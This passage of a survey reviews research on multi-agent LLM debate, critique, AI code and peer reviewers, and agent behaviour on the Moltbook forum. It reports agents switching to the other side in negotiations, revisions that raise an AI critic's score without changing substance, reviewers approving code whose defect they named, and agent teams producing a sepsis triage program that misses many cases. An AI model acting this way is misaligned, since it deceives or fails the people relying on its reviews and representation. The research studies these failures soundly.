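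The varied start alone is less convincing. It beat voting in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it drew ten answers while the vote used only five. It also discards information. If eight of ten answers match, that is a reason to favour the shared answer, but the selection deliberately reduces its share.

Another proof, by Hu and colleagues (2025), gives conditions under which debate does better than voting. It assumes that responses are independent once the underlying concept is fixed. Yoa, Sim and colleagues explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) that the proof also requires at least one initial response that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. Such a response can persuade the other agents, whereas in the counting model a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one. The two proofs are compatible because they make different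 assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good answer.

In a method by Yoa and colleagues, a leader agent answers alone and consults other agents only if its word probabilities suggest that it is unsure. On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for ordinary debate. Its lead over voting was only four problems, but it used about 1,100 tokens per problem, while voting used 5,200 and debate 11,800.

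Choi and colleagues also modified their own debates to favor correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the result from voting. In another, any agent that gave a correct answer kept it from then on, and the five-round average rose from 71% to 83%. This second method requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how often an agent gave a correct answer that the group did not end up choosing.

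Two other ways to break the symmetry are pruning redundant answers between rounds and training models specifically for debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) studies the second and also explains why accuracy often rises in the early rounds and then falls. At first, the agents are still fairly independent, and criticism corrects their errors. Later, fewer errors remain, and the agents' growing correlation makes the final vote less useful.

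### Debate against voting at the same cost

Agents in a debate read each other's messages as well as writing their own, so a debate costs more than a vote among the same number of agents. The money spent on a debate could instead buy more separate answers. *PACE*, published in November 2026, sets out rules for making such comparisons fair.

It also proves what debate can't do when all the agents have the same information. Let *Y* be the correct answer. If no agent has private evidence that says anything about *Y* beyond what the shared context already says, then

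*I*(*Y*; transcript | shared context) = 0

The data processing inequality applies to a whole discussion as well as to a chain of rewrites, so talking cannot add information that the agents did not already have between them. Discussion can still help, because a problem such as a long sum may contain all the information needed to solve it and still take work to solve. Agents can do that work by debating, or by making separate attempts and then voting.

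The paper's experiment compared debate with voting on 250 exam questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using about as much compute as 22 separate answers. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with less compute. The 95% interval for the difference is from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the result mainly rules out a large advantage for debate.

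The debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. In a placebo condition, the researchers replaced the peers' messages with messages about other questions. Accuracy was 55.0%, so most of the debaters' performance did not depend on relevant messages from their peers.

An alternative is to record each agent's answer before it reads the others' and count those answers. In this experiment, that would have saved 78% of the debate's tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. In a feed, a coordinator could do something similar by giving full weight only to agents that reported an observation before reading anyone else's account of it.

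*PACE* also reanalyses nine published studies containing 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one agent, but 53 of these wins disappeared when the single agent could sample several answers. On average, the teams scored 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably makes teams look worse than the wider literature would. The lost wins are more informative because they show how much a result can depend on the baseline.

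### When each agent knows something different

Private information removes the theorem's main obstacle, because agents then have something to tell each other. *PACE* tested this by giving five agents a choice between four candidates. Every agent saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one. The agents could find the right candidate only by pooling what they knew.

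| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages from other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among five partial views | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 partial views | 1.0% |

Debate did better than voting, as the theory allows, but worse than guessing. Every agent disclosed all its private criteria in only 6% of cases. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice only 4% of the time in debate, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. Agreement made agents less likely to use the evidence that would have corrected their error.

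The 30-view vote did worst even though the voters did not communicate. Each voter saw the same four misleading criteria, so extra votes only made the wrong candidate more likely to win. An agent network could fail in the same way if every agent relied on one faulty error monitor, even if the coordinator carefully isolated the agents from one another.

The model in this test was small, and a stronger one might share its evidence more fully. In the same paper, combining Llama with a Qwen model reduced the correlation between agents' correctness by 0.175 but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points. Running a program produces a new signal, unlike another agent's opinion. On 80 programming tasks with split information and an external check on the code, debate scored 8.7 points higher than the version with irrelevant messages. The interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8, so the gain is promising but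 uncertain.

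## Does asking agents to criticise each other add anything new?

In those programming tasks, running the code gave the debaters information that none of them had. Many systems instead ask agents to criticise each other's work, and the responses can range from compliments to new observations.

### Three critiques of one guess

Agent D read only the monitoring agent's report and guessed that the 14:00 release had broken the database connection. Suppose a coordinator then asks three more agents to criticise D's post.

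Agent J writes, "Good analysis. The database explanation fits the timing, but we should keep monitoring." This restates D's claim and adds only praise and a caveat that would fit almost any diagnosis.

Agent K writes, "A broken database connection would normally stop almost every order, so a 4% failure rate suggests another cause." No earlier post contains this objection. K drew it from what its model learned in training, without looking at anything new.

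Agent L opens the database's connection log and writes, "The log shows no failed connections since 14:00." This is a new signal, like agent E's reading of the payment log.

Likelihood ratios measure the difference between these critiques. Here, each ratio is the probability of the critique if D is wrong divided by its probability if D is right. J would have written the same post either way, so its ratio is 1. Suppose K's model raises this kind of objection to 60% of wrong diagnoses and 30% of right ones, which gives K a ratio of 2. Suppose also that the log would be clean 95% of the time if D were wrong and 5% of the time if D were right, which gives L a ratio of 19. A coordinator who starts out 50% sure that D is wrong should stay at 50% after J's post, but move to 67% after K's alone or 95% after L's alone. A second copy of K's model making the same objection would add little.

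### A second look at one's own answer

A model that criticises its own answer gets another chance to work on the problem but no new information, and early research suggested that this rarely helped. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models are fundamentally limited at correcting themselves without an outside signal. In the 2026 paper's own tests, the weaker models fixed their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that strong models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are harder to fix.

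More recent results are better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), asking models to revise their answers raised scores on every benchmark in results pooled across models. Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models on two of the hardest benchmarks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it changed too many good answers.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested whether writing out a critique before revising helps. For a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the critique raised the score on 500 maths problems from 55.6% to 58.0%, or 12 more correct answers. Scores on two harder sets rose by 5 and 6.7 points, but each gain amounts to only two problems.

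The word "cannot" is therefore out of date. The gains are modest, though, and like those from debate, they tend to be largest when the first answers are poor.

### How well critics tell good work from bad

A different model may find errors that the author can't. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this with short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them passed the tests visible to the model, but 110 failed hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, audited each faulty function and 150 correct ones eight times, without access to the hidden tests.

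The auditor flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions in a single reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. Eight independent readings would have flagged about 60%, so the auditor must have kept flagging many of the same functions.

The next table gives the share of faulty code and the share of correct code that received at least one flag in several of Dong's tests. The first share divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of a flag.

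| Critic and task | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other company's model, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Stronger model from the author's company, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| Three model families, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, whole problem as the task, 8 readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, one step as the task, 8 readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
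| Scientific code, one step as the task, 1 reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |

More readings catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, so a flag from any one of them is weaker evidence of a fault. The absence of flags is also weak evidence that the code is correct. If a function has a 40% chance of being faulty, eight readings of the first kind without a flag lower that chance only to 36%.

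The stronger model rarely rated a problem as serious enough to block the code, and its sampling was also less random, so the second row does not show that it was bad at reviewing code. When Dong counted every comment as a flag, the model flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions and 34.0% of the correct ones, a ratio of 1.7.

The way the prompt described the task also changed the results. The scientific programs solved research problems in steps, and when the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor sometimes flagged a step for not solving all of it. Naming the step as the task nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also caught fewer faults.

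Some faults could not be found from the text alone. Of the 110 faulty functions, 57 were missed in every reading by the first three model families. For 44 of these, two AI raters judged that the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required.

### Adding an outside check

Dong also compared the auditor with programs that apply fixed rules. On 140 faulty pieces of data, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 and the auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were unrelated. The program therefore added far more to the auditor's results than another reading by the same model probably would have.

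A program can detect only the errors its rules cover. A program that traced reported numbers to their source files caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 false results whose numbers matched in every file. The auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

These comparisons are between a model and a program, so they do not measure how much a model improves as a critic when it can run code or search for sources. Measuring that would require giving the same model the same work with and without tools.

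### Do several AI reviewers find different problems?

Scientific peer review is a good place to look for overlap, because several reviewers read the same paper separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the original human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could search the web and run the papers' code.

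The researchers paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms matched in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviews, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviews. Length explains part of this sevenfold gap, because longer reviews produce many more pairs that don't match. AI reviews were limited to five points and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. At those average lengths, a point in an AI review has roughly 0.9 matches in another AI review, and a point in a human review has roughly 0.3 in another human review, so the gap per point is about threefold.

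Still, 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel might therefore be useful, while a second would add less.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked at reviews that conferences and journals actually received. A language model listed the problems in each review and matched them across reviews of the same paper. If *G*_A and *G*_B are the problems in two reviews, their overlap is

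*o*(A, B) = |*G*_A ∩ *G*_B| / min(|*G*_A|, |*G*_B|)

If one review lists six problems, another lists eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews in both years raised just over seven problems each. The number of new problems in a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46, which is still most of them.

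Gusev used a detector to identify reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. In 2026 and 2027, two such reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 points more than two other reviews did. To test whether shared wording made the problems easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of older human reviews while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by only 0.5 points, and rewriting from an outline by 0.9. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the content.

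Overlap between reviews that the detector did not flag also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Perhaps some of those reviewers took ideas from a model and wrote them up themselves, but the data can't show this.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers also repeat themselves from one paper to the next. The phrase "if not, can you comment on" appeared in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Like agent J's caveat, a question that suits almost any paper gives readers little information about the one under review.

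Studies of code review report much less overlap. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), three models all found the same problem in only 11 cases, and many problems appeared in only one model's review. *SWR-Bench* (2025) also found little overlap between models, but five runs of a single model had only 27 correct findings in common. Low overlap can therefore come from chance as well as from different knowledge. Combining several reviews improved the results in either case.

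Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) conclude instead in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* that code-reviewing models mostly find the same bugs. Their evidence is weak because they report that two models' combined findings cover fewer real bugs than one of those models found alone, which is impossible if the combination keeps every finding.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between papers and code. A reviewer limited to five points will probably choose the most obvious ones, and so will the next reviewer.

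### When critique changes only the wording

A critique can be correct without improving the work. Dong added a sentence to the auditor's instructions telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. In a sample of 56 faulty functions, the number it flagged rose from 10 to 25. After the author model had revised its code once, the share passing the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1, so the extra sentence may not have improved the code.

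Revision can also satisfy a critic without fixing anything. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite a research paper using an AI review of it. The scientific content was supposed to stay the same, yet AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points. A coordinator that judged revisions by the critic's score would have counted the rewrite as an improvement.

Sometimes the critic finds the fault and approves the work anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), the Haiku model at its high-effort setting accepted 28 wrong software changes, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. A coordinator that recorded only "approved" would have lost the descriptions of those defects.

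### When an agent takes on its partner's role

An agent assigned to criticise others is useful only while it stays in that role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an agent drops its assigned role and starts to behave like its partner. They call this echoing, but it differs from the echo effect in which agents rephrase the same signal.

In most of the conversations, one agent was a customer and the other a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Each had private goals and tools. The researchers tested 66 configurations, pairing 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, in more than 2,500 conversations. In one example, a customer agent trying to book a room began talking like the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted the package that the customer agent proposed.

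Agents switched roles in about 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. GPT-4o judged whether a switch had occurred, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. Models that reasoned before answering switched in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The switch came at turn 7.6 on average. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so tracking only completed deals would not have revealed the problem.

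Telling agents to represent only their own side helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still switched in 64% to 73% of conversations. Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every message worked better, reducing the rate to 9%. However, the researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, excluding Gemini because of technical problems, so comparing 9% with the overall averages overstates the improvement.

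None of these agents was a critic, and rates were lower in conversations between a doctor and a patient, where the agents had no competing goals. Still, in a long exchange with an author, a critic could similarly start defending the draft. Having critics write their objections before any discussion would avoid most of that risk.

### Training agents to judge what they read

Developers can also train a model to criticise better. *Learning from Self-Debate* starts from the counting model of debate, in which agents give an answer more weight each time they read it and become no more accurate on average. It then adds a private critique, which is the agent's own judgement of the answers it reads.

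As before, *p* is the agent's chance of being right, *A* its total weight and *m* the number of answers it reads. The critique adds a further weight *b*, of which an average of *g* goes to the right answer. The critique's advantage is δ = *g* − *bp*, and the expected new probability is

E[*p*′] = *p* + δ / (*A* + *b* + *m*)

For instance, an agent with *p* = 0.6 and *A* = 10 reads three answers, and its critique adds a weight of 2. If 1.2 of that goes to the right answer, δ is 0 and the expected probability stays at 60%, because the critique only repeats what the agent already believed. If 1.6 goes to the right answer, δ is 0.4 and the expected probability rises to 62.7%. The same δ would add only 2 percentage points in the next round, because the agent's total weight has grown to 15.

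To increase this advantage, the researchers had a model answer each maths problem eight times. They then showed it two of its own conflicting answers, usually the two most common, and asked it to solve the problem again. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, both at first and after reading the pair. Agreeing with the more common answer therefore earned a positive reward only when that answer was right.

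The baseline was similar training that left out the paired answers. Each score is an average over four sets of maths problems, with five agents and one round of debate.

| Model | Training | Vote before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
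| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate helped the self-debate models more in every case, as expected if their private critique had improved. But the training also generated up to twice as many answers per problem, so extra practice may explain some of the gain. Three of the four problem sets have only 30 or 40 questions each. For the largest model, a vote among separate answers, 32 on the small sets and 4 on the large one, averaged 65.0%, which is better than debate but usually takes more answers.

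The method also requires problems with known answers. Nobody can reward a critique of agent D's guess this way until an engineer has found the real cause.

### Review inside a working team

In practice, a critic also has to get someone to act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. On the test patients, catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

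A manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a program that a single agent wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work. They tried using separate reviewers, having coders review each other, and having the manager review the work. They also repeated all three arrangements with instructions to test the whole system and consider its safety. None reliably brought the teams back to the single agent's level, on this task or on a second one, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation.

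The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system who could change any file. The researchers attribute much of the original problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves it to others to act. On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

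That analysis left out the teams with reviewers, so it doesn't show why review failed. But all the agents could run commands, and some reviewers had instructions to test the whole system, so tools and instructions are evidently not always enough to make review work.

### What makes a critique informative

Kim and Torr (2025) state in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* that debate works best when the agents are diverse, their critiques refer to explicit steps or facts, and the judge rewards reasoning that it can verify. The evidence for diversity is mixed. Dong's rule-based program and AI auditor complemented each other well, but pooling readings from three model families also added many false alarms. The case for explicit facts is stronger, because a coordinator can check a log entry or a failed test without trusting the critic.

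A critique is informative to the extent that it would have been different if the claim had been true. A coordinator could therefore ask each critic of D's post for an observation that would distinguish a broken database connection from other causes. J has none, and L has already made one. K's objection suggests another, since a broken connection should also have stopped searches if the shop's search page uses the same connection. The coordinator can then assign one agent to open the search page and report what happens.

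## What has been seen on networks where deployed agents post?

Moltbook, an agent-only forum that launched in January 2026, is a large public record of what agents write when no coordinator assigns them work. Agents belonging to many people read the same feeds and post there. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from roughly 185,000 agents, up to 6 October.

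*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers Moltbook's first 60 days, and half of the comments in its data had appeared by the ninth day. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. Most detailed studies of content date from the launch period, so they describe a busier and more chaotic platform than Moltbook was in autumn 2026.

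### How an agent reads and posts

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses Moltbook's own instruction files to trace how agents come to post there. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on a user's computer. To join, an agent installs a file with instructions to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals, about every four hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Each time, the agent checks the feed and may comment on a post or write one of its own. The instructions include the line "communities need participation to thrive", so an agent with nothing to report still has a reason to write.

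Small changes to these files had large effects. When the interval dropped to 30 minutes, posts grew faster than comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. A redesign of the checklist around 1 March cut daily posts by 48%. A figure from one week may therefore not hold for the next, even if the agents' models stay the same.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the context window of one representative agent when it replies. The agent's instructions, tool descriptions, identity files and recent history take up about 25,300 tokens, so a 200-token post makes up less than 0.8% of the total. The researchers conclude that these fixed files largely determine what agents write. But token counts are a poor guide to influence, because a short question at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer.

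They also observed that an agent loses whatever it reads on the feed after the session unless it decides to save it. This matters more for remixing, because it means the agent has one good opportunity to reword a post, while reading it.

### How much of the text is copied

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed Moltbook's first 3.5 days and found that 34.1% of about 129,000 posts and comments were exact copies. The most common message, which began "we are drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times, and the second most common advertised a cryptocurrency. Holtz writes that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages, but the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, or 7.5%, so the 16.1% figure is doubtful.

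*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days, ending on 5 February. Exact copies made up 51.2% of comments, while 79.4% of posts were original. These figures seem to conflict with Holtz's copied share of 34%, partly because they separate posts from comments. Pooling the two gives a copied share of about 42%, which is closer to Holtz's. The mix of messages cannot explain the rest of the gap, because Holtz's data contained proportionally more comments, which agents copied more often than posts.

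The ten busiest agents in Zhang and colleagues' data wrote 48% of all comments, and a single comment appeared 10,637 times. With activity this concentrated, one new script could noticeably raise the whole platform's duplication rate.

The archives also contain different comments. Zhang and colleagues' archive has 345,580 comments from all nine days, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report 2.2 million comments on one day between 4 and 6 February. Nobody has shown that the smaller archive is a representative sample.

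Spam also makes up much of the longer record. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia looked for threads with a lot of repeated text and few distinct authors. They classified 0.8% of posts as flooded by spam, but those posts held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all stored comments. An overall duplication rate therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher includes these threads.

Exact matching can also miss repetition in posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.1% of posts in Moltbook's largest community were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens. These commands made up about 41% of all posts in their data, which run to 9 March. Exact matching counts two commands as different texts if they name different amounts, even though neither gives a reader any information.

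| Study | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | exact copies among all messages | 34.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January – 5 February | exact copies among comments | 51.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January – 5 February | exact copies among posts | 20.6% |
| Dube and colleagues | 27 January – 18 February | comments on formulaic topics | 47.9% |
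| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | comments in threads flooded by spam | about 50% |

### Three kinds of comment with little substance

Dube and colleagues report that 62.3% of comments had little substance, a total that includes their figure in the table. They sort these comments into pleasantries, such as welcoming a new member; automated or promotional comments; and what they call default-mode completions, which are plausible replies that nominally address a post but add no information. Agent J's "Good analysis", in the checkout example, would fall somewhere between a pleasantry and a default-mode completion.

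The researchers identified the three types by reading examples and did not measure how common each one was. The 47.9% figure comes from their software, which grouped the English comments by topic and labelled an entire topic formulaic if at least 79% of its comments were near-duplicates of others in it.

The remaining 14.4%, or 408,466 comments, have no assigned topic. This is exactly the number of comments that the language filter did not classify as English, so the headline figure counts every comment in Chinese or Spanish as lacking substance. Among English comments alone, the share counted as lacking substance is 56%. That figure may still be too high or too low, because nobody checked the labels against human judgement.

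Posts did much better, with only 4.7% labelled low in substance. Agents seem to write their own posts but fill other agents' threads with stock replies.

### Comments that ignore their posts

Shekkizhar and Earle tested whether comments were related to the posts above them. For about 50,000 comments, they compared the words each comment shared with its own post and with ten random posts. They report that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post.

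Word overlap somewhat overstates how many comments are unrelated to their posts, because a comment can discuss a post in different words. In the same sample, 56% of comments shared no content words with their post, but embeddings showed that 29% of those, or about one in six of all comments, were still related to the post in meaning.

Zerhoudi and colleagues reached a similar result with a classifier trained on human debates. It found no argumentative connection between the comment and the earlier message in 64.6% of pairs. The comment supported the earlier message in 34.2% of pairs, rephrased it in 1.3%, and disagreed with it in 0.01%. The last figure is so low that the classifier may be missing some disagreement.

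Later comments also repeated earlier ones. In Shekkizhar and Earle's data, 32% of the words in the fifteenth comment on a post were new to the thread, compared with 10% in the thirtieth. Some decline is inevitable because common words appear early in any growing text. The researchers did not measure human threads, so the data do not show whether agent threads add fewer new words than human ones.

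Agents rarely replied to one another's comments. In Shekkizhar and Earle's data, 95% of comments were direct answers to a post. The average comment depth in Holtz's data was 1.07, where a direct answer to a post has a depth of 1, a reply to that answer has a depth of 2, and so on.

The October data look slightly better. After removing spam, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13% of threads with 25 to 99 comments had no nested replies. In the typical thread of this size, the longest reply chain reached a depth of 3. Larger threads were hardly any deeper, so extra comments mostly made a discussion wider.

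### Links and outside information

Moltbook's agents seldom cite outside sources. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links, of which 1,439 led to the research archive arXiv and 290 to Wikipedia, or 0.18% together. Nearly half of all the links led to one site, clawhub.ai, and most of the links appeared in comments, a pattern the researchers attribute to spam. Excluding clawhub.ai would raise the combined share of arXiv and Wikipedia links to only 0.34%.

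This does not make Moltbook a closed loop, because an agent can bring in new information without linking to anything. Agent E's reading of the payment log, for example, contained no link. Dube and colleagues read 300 posts and found that 103 were about the agent's own work or tasks. Some of those posts probably contain real observations from outside the network, but readers can't check them without a link or a log.

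### Copies without chains

Several groups found both copied templates and parallel, unconnected comments in different archives, so the evidence for these is strong, and much stronger than the evidence for long remix chains. A template that appears 2,623 times can have been copied straight from the same original each time, rather than rewritten from one copy to the next. Exact copies lose nothing, so the gradual loss of hedges and sources in laboratory chains does not apply to them.

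Holtz concludes that agents were not producing many near-duplicates or paraphrases, but bases this on Jaccard overlap, which cannot detect most paraphrases. The average overlap between different messages was 0.041, but agent B's faithful rewording of the checkout report scored only 0.07 against the original.

Comparing sampled pairs can also miss widespread paraphrasing. Holtz's data contained roughly 85,000 messages, excluding copies. If each message had ten paraphrases in the data and the pairs were drawn at random, only about one pair in 8,500 would match a message with its paraphrase, so the average overlap would barely change.

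One of Holtz's own figures suggests that lightly edited copies were common. In 0.20% of the sampled pairs, the overlap was above 0.5. If the sample was random, the average message had about 170 others that overlapped with it that much. A few large families of similar messages could produce this result, as could very short messages that share a couple of words. The list of common templates includes two versions of the same cryptocurrency advertisement. Dube and colleagues' formulaic topics also contain more than a million near-duplicates, though many of these may be exact copies.

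The most direct measurement of rewording is therefore Zerhoudi and colleagues' 1.3%. Rephrasing became more common deeper in a thread, as would be expected from remixing, but few threads went deep. The classifier also compared each message only with the one it answered, so it would miss cases where an agent read a post in the feed and wrote its own version as a new post. Any measure of thread depth would miss these cases too.

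Finding such chains would require matching posts by meaning, ordering them by time, and checking which earlier posts each agent could see. The Moltbook studies described here did not do this, so they do not establish how common long chains are. They do show that most visible interaction stops after one step.

### Do the agents become more alike?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for convergence during the first weeks. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and compared the averages across days. The average settled quickly, but individual posts stayed far apart, and each post's ten nearest neighbours came no closer after the first three days. Agents were also as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it.

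The researchers then looked for influence between agents. For each comment, they compared the commenter's previous 20 and next 20 posts with the post it had commented on. On average, the later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones. Agents also did not move towards the style or subjects of their own best-rated posts, so votes had no visible effect either.

This test could easily miss occasional remixing. Suppose 19 of an agent's next 20 posts have a similarity of 0.10 to the post it commented on, and the other is a remix with a similarity of 0.90. The average rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. The test also leaves out the comment itself, where an agent is most likely to repeat what it has just read.

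A longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), found some narrowing. It combined three archives covering 27 January to 15 June and followed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. It measured an agent's own diversity in a given week as the average cosine distance between pairs of its messages. It measured the agent's distinctiveness as the average distance from each of its messages to the nearest messages by five other agents that week.

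Over the weeks, individual agents' posts became less varied and slightly more similar to those of other agents. One change can happen without the other, because an agent can write about many subjects in the same way as everyone else, or repeat an unusual idea every day. The agents' posts also became modestly less similar to a sample of human posts on Reddit.

The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues covered a few weeks and included every newcomer, while Lai and colleagues followed regular agents for longer. A steady supply of new agents can keep a platform varied even if each agent repeats itself more over time. Nearest-neighbour comparisons are also more sensitive than daily averages to small groups of similar messages. However, they don't show which agent wrote first or whether one had read the other, so a common script or model could produce the same similarity.

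*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) studies how Moltbook's communities develop distinctive language, using 100 days of data up to 6 May. As its title indicates, it favours attraction over adaptation as the explanation, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents changed little after contact with others.

### The people behind the agents

Human involvement makes all these results harder to interpret. A user can tell an agent what to post, give it a subject, or run a script that posts under an agent's name. Dube and colleagues cite *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), in which 54.8% of agents showed signs of human influence and four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which also suggests that people were often present.

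Researchers disagree about how many people ran the agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human operators behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched agents to accounts on the social network X. They found 106,916 accounts, almost all linked to one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

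The matching does not support that conclusion, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description, and the typical account had no followers. The Wiz figure covers every registered agent, but only about 12% of them ever posted, so it cannot show how many people controlled the active ones.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of bot farms. They checked agents for signs of coordination (numbered names, identical messages, or matching hours of activity) and found at least one in 13.7% of them. One name appeared in 141 numbered versions, and 136 agent names posted the same token-creation command a total of 2,411 times. Some of these signs are weak by themselves, because two unrelated agents might post the same popular template. But it is hard to explain 136 names posting the same command as agents reading and copying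 each other.

A reader of the feed gets no more evidence from 136 identical messages posted by one script than from one message, and the same is true of duplicates that agents copy from each other. The difference between the two causes is crucial for a study of how agents influence each other, because much of Moltbook's duplication could have occurred even if no agent had read another agent's post.

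Users also contribute to the variety of what agents post. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53. Users whose agents stayed varied tended to value novelty, give their agents broad material, and change that material when the output became repetitive. Users of more typical agents also noticed repetition but cared less about avoiding it. The two groups did not differ in how often they intervened, which suggests that what users gave their agents mattered more than how often they gave it. These are associations in a small group of volunteers, and the researchers selected many of the agents because they were already novel. Communities with more of these varied agents also had more varied output from everyone else, but lively communities may attract both varied agents and varied posts.

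### Agents that had a reason to read each other

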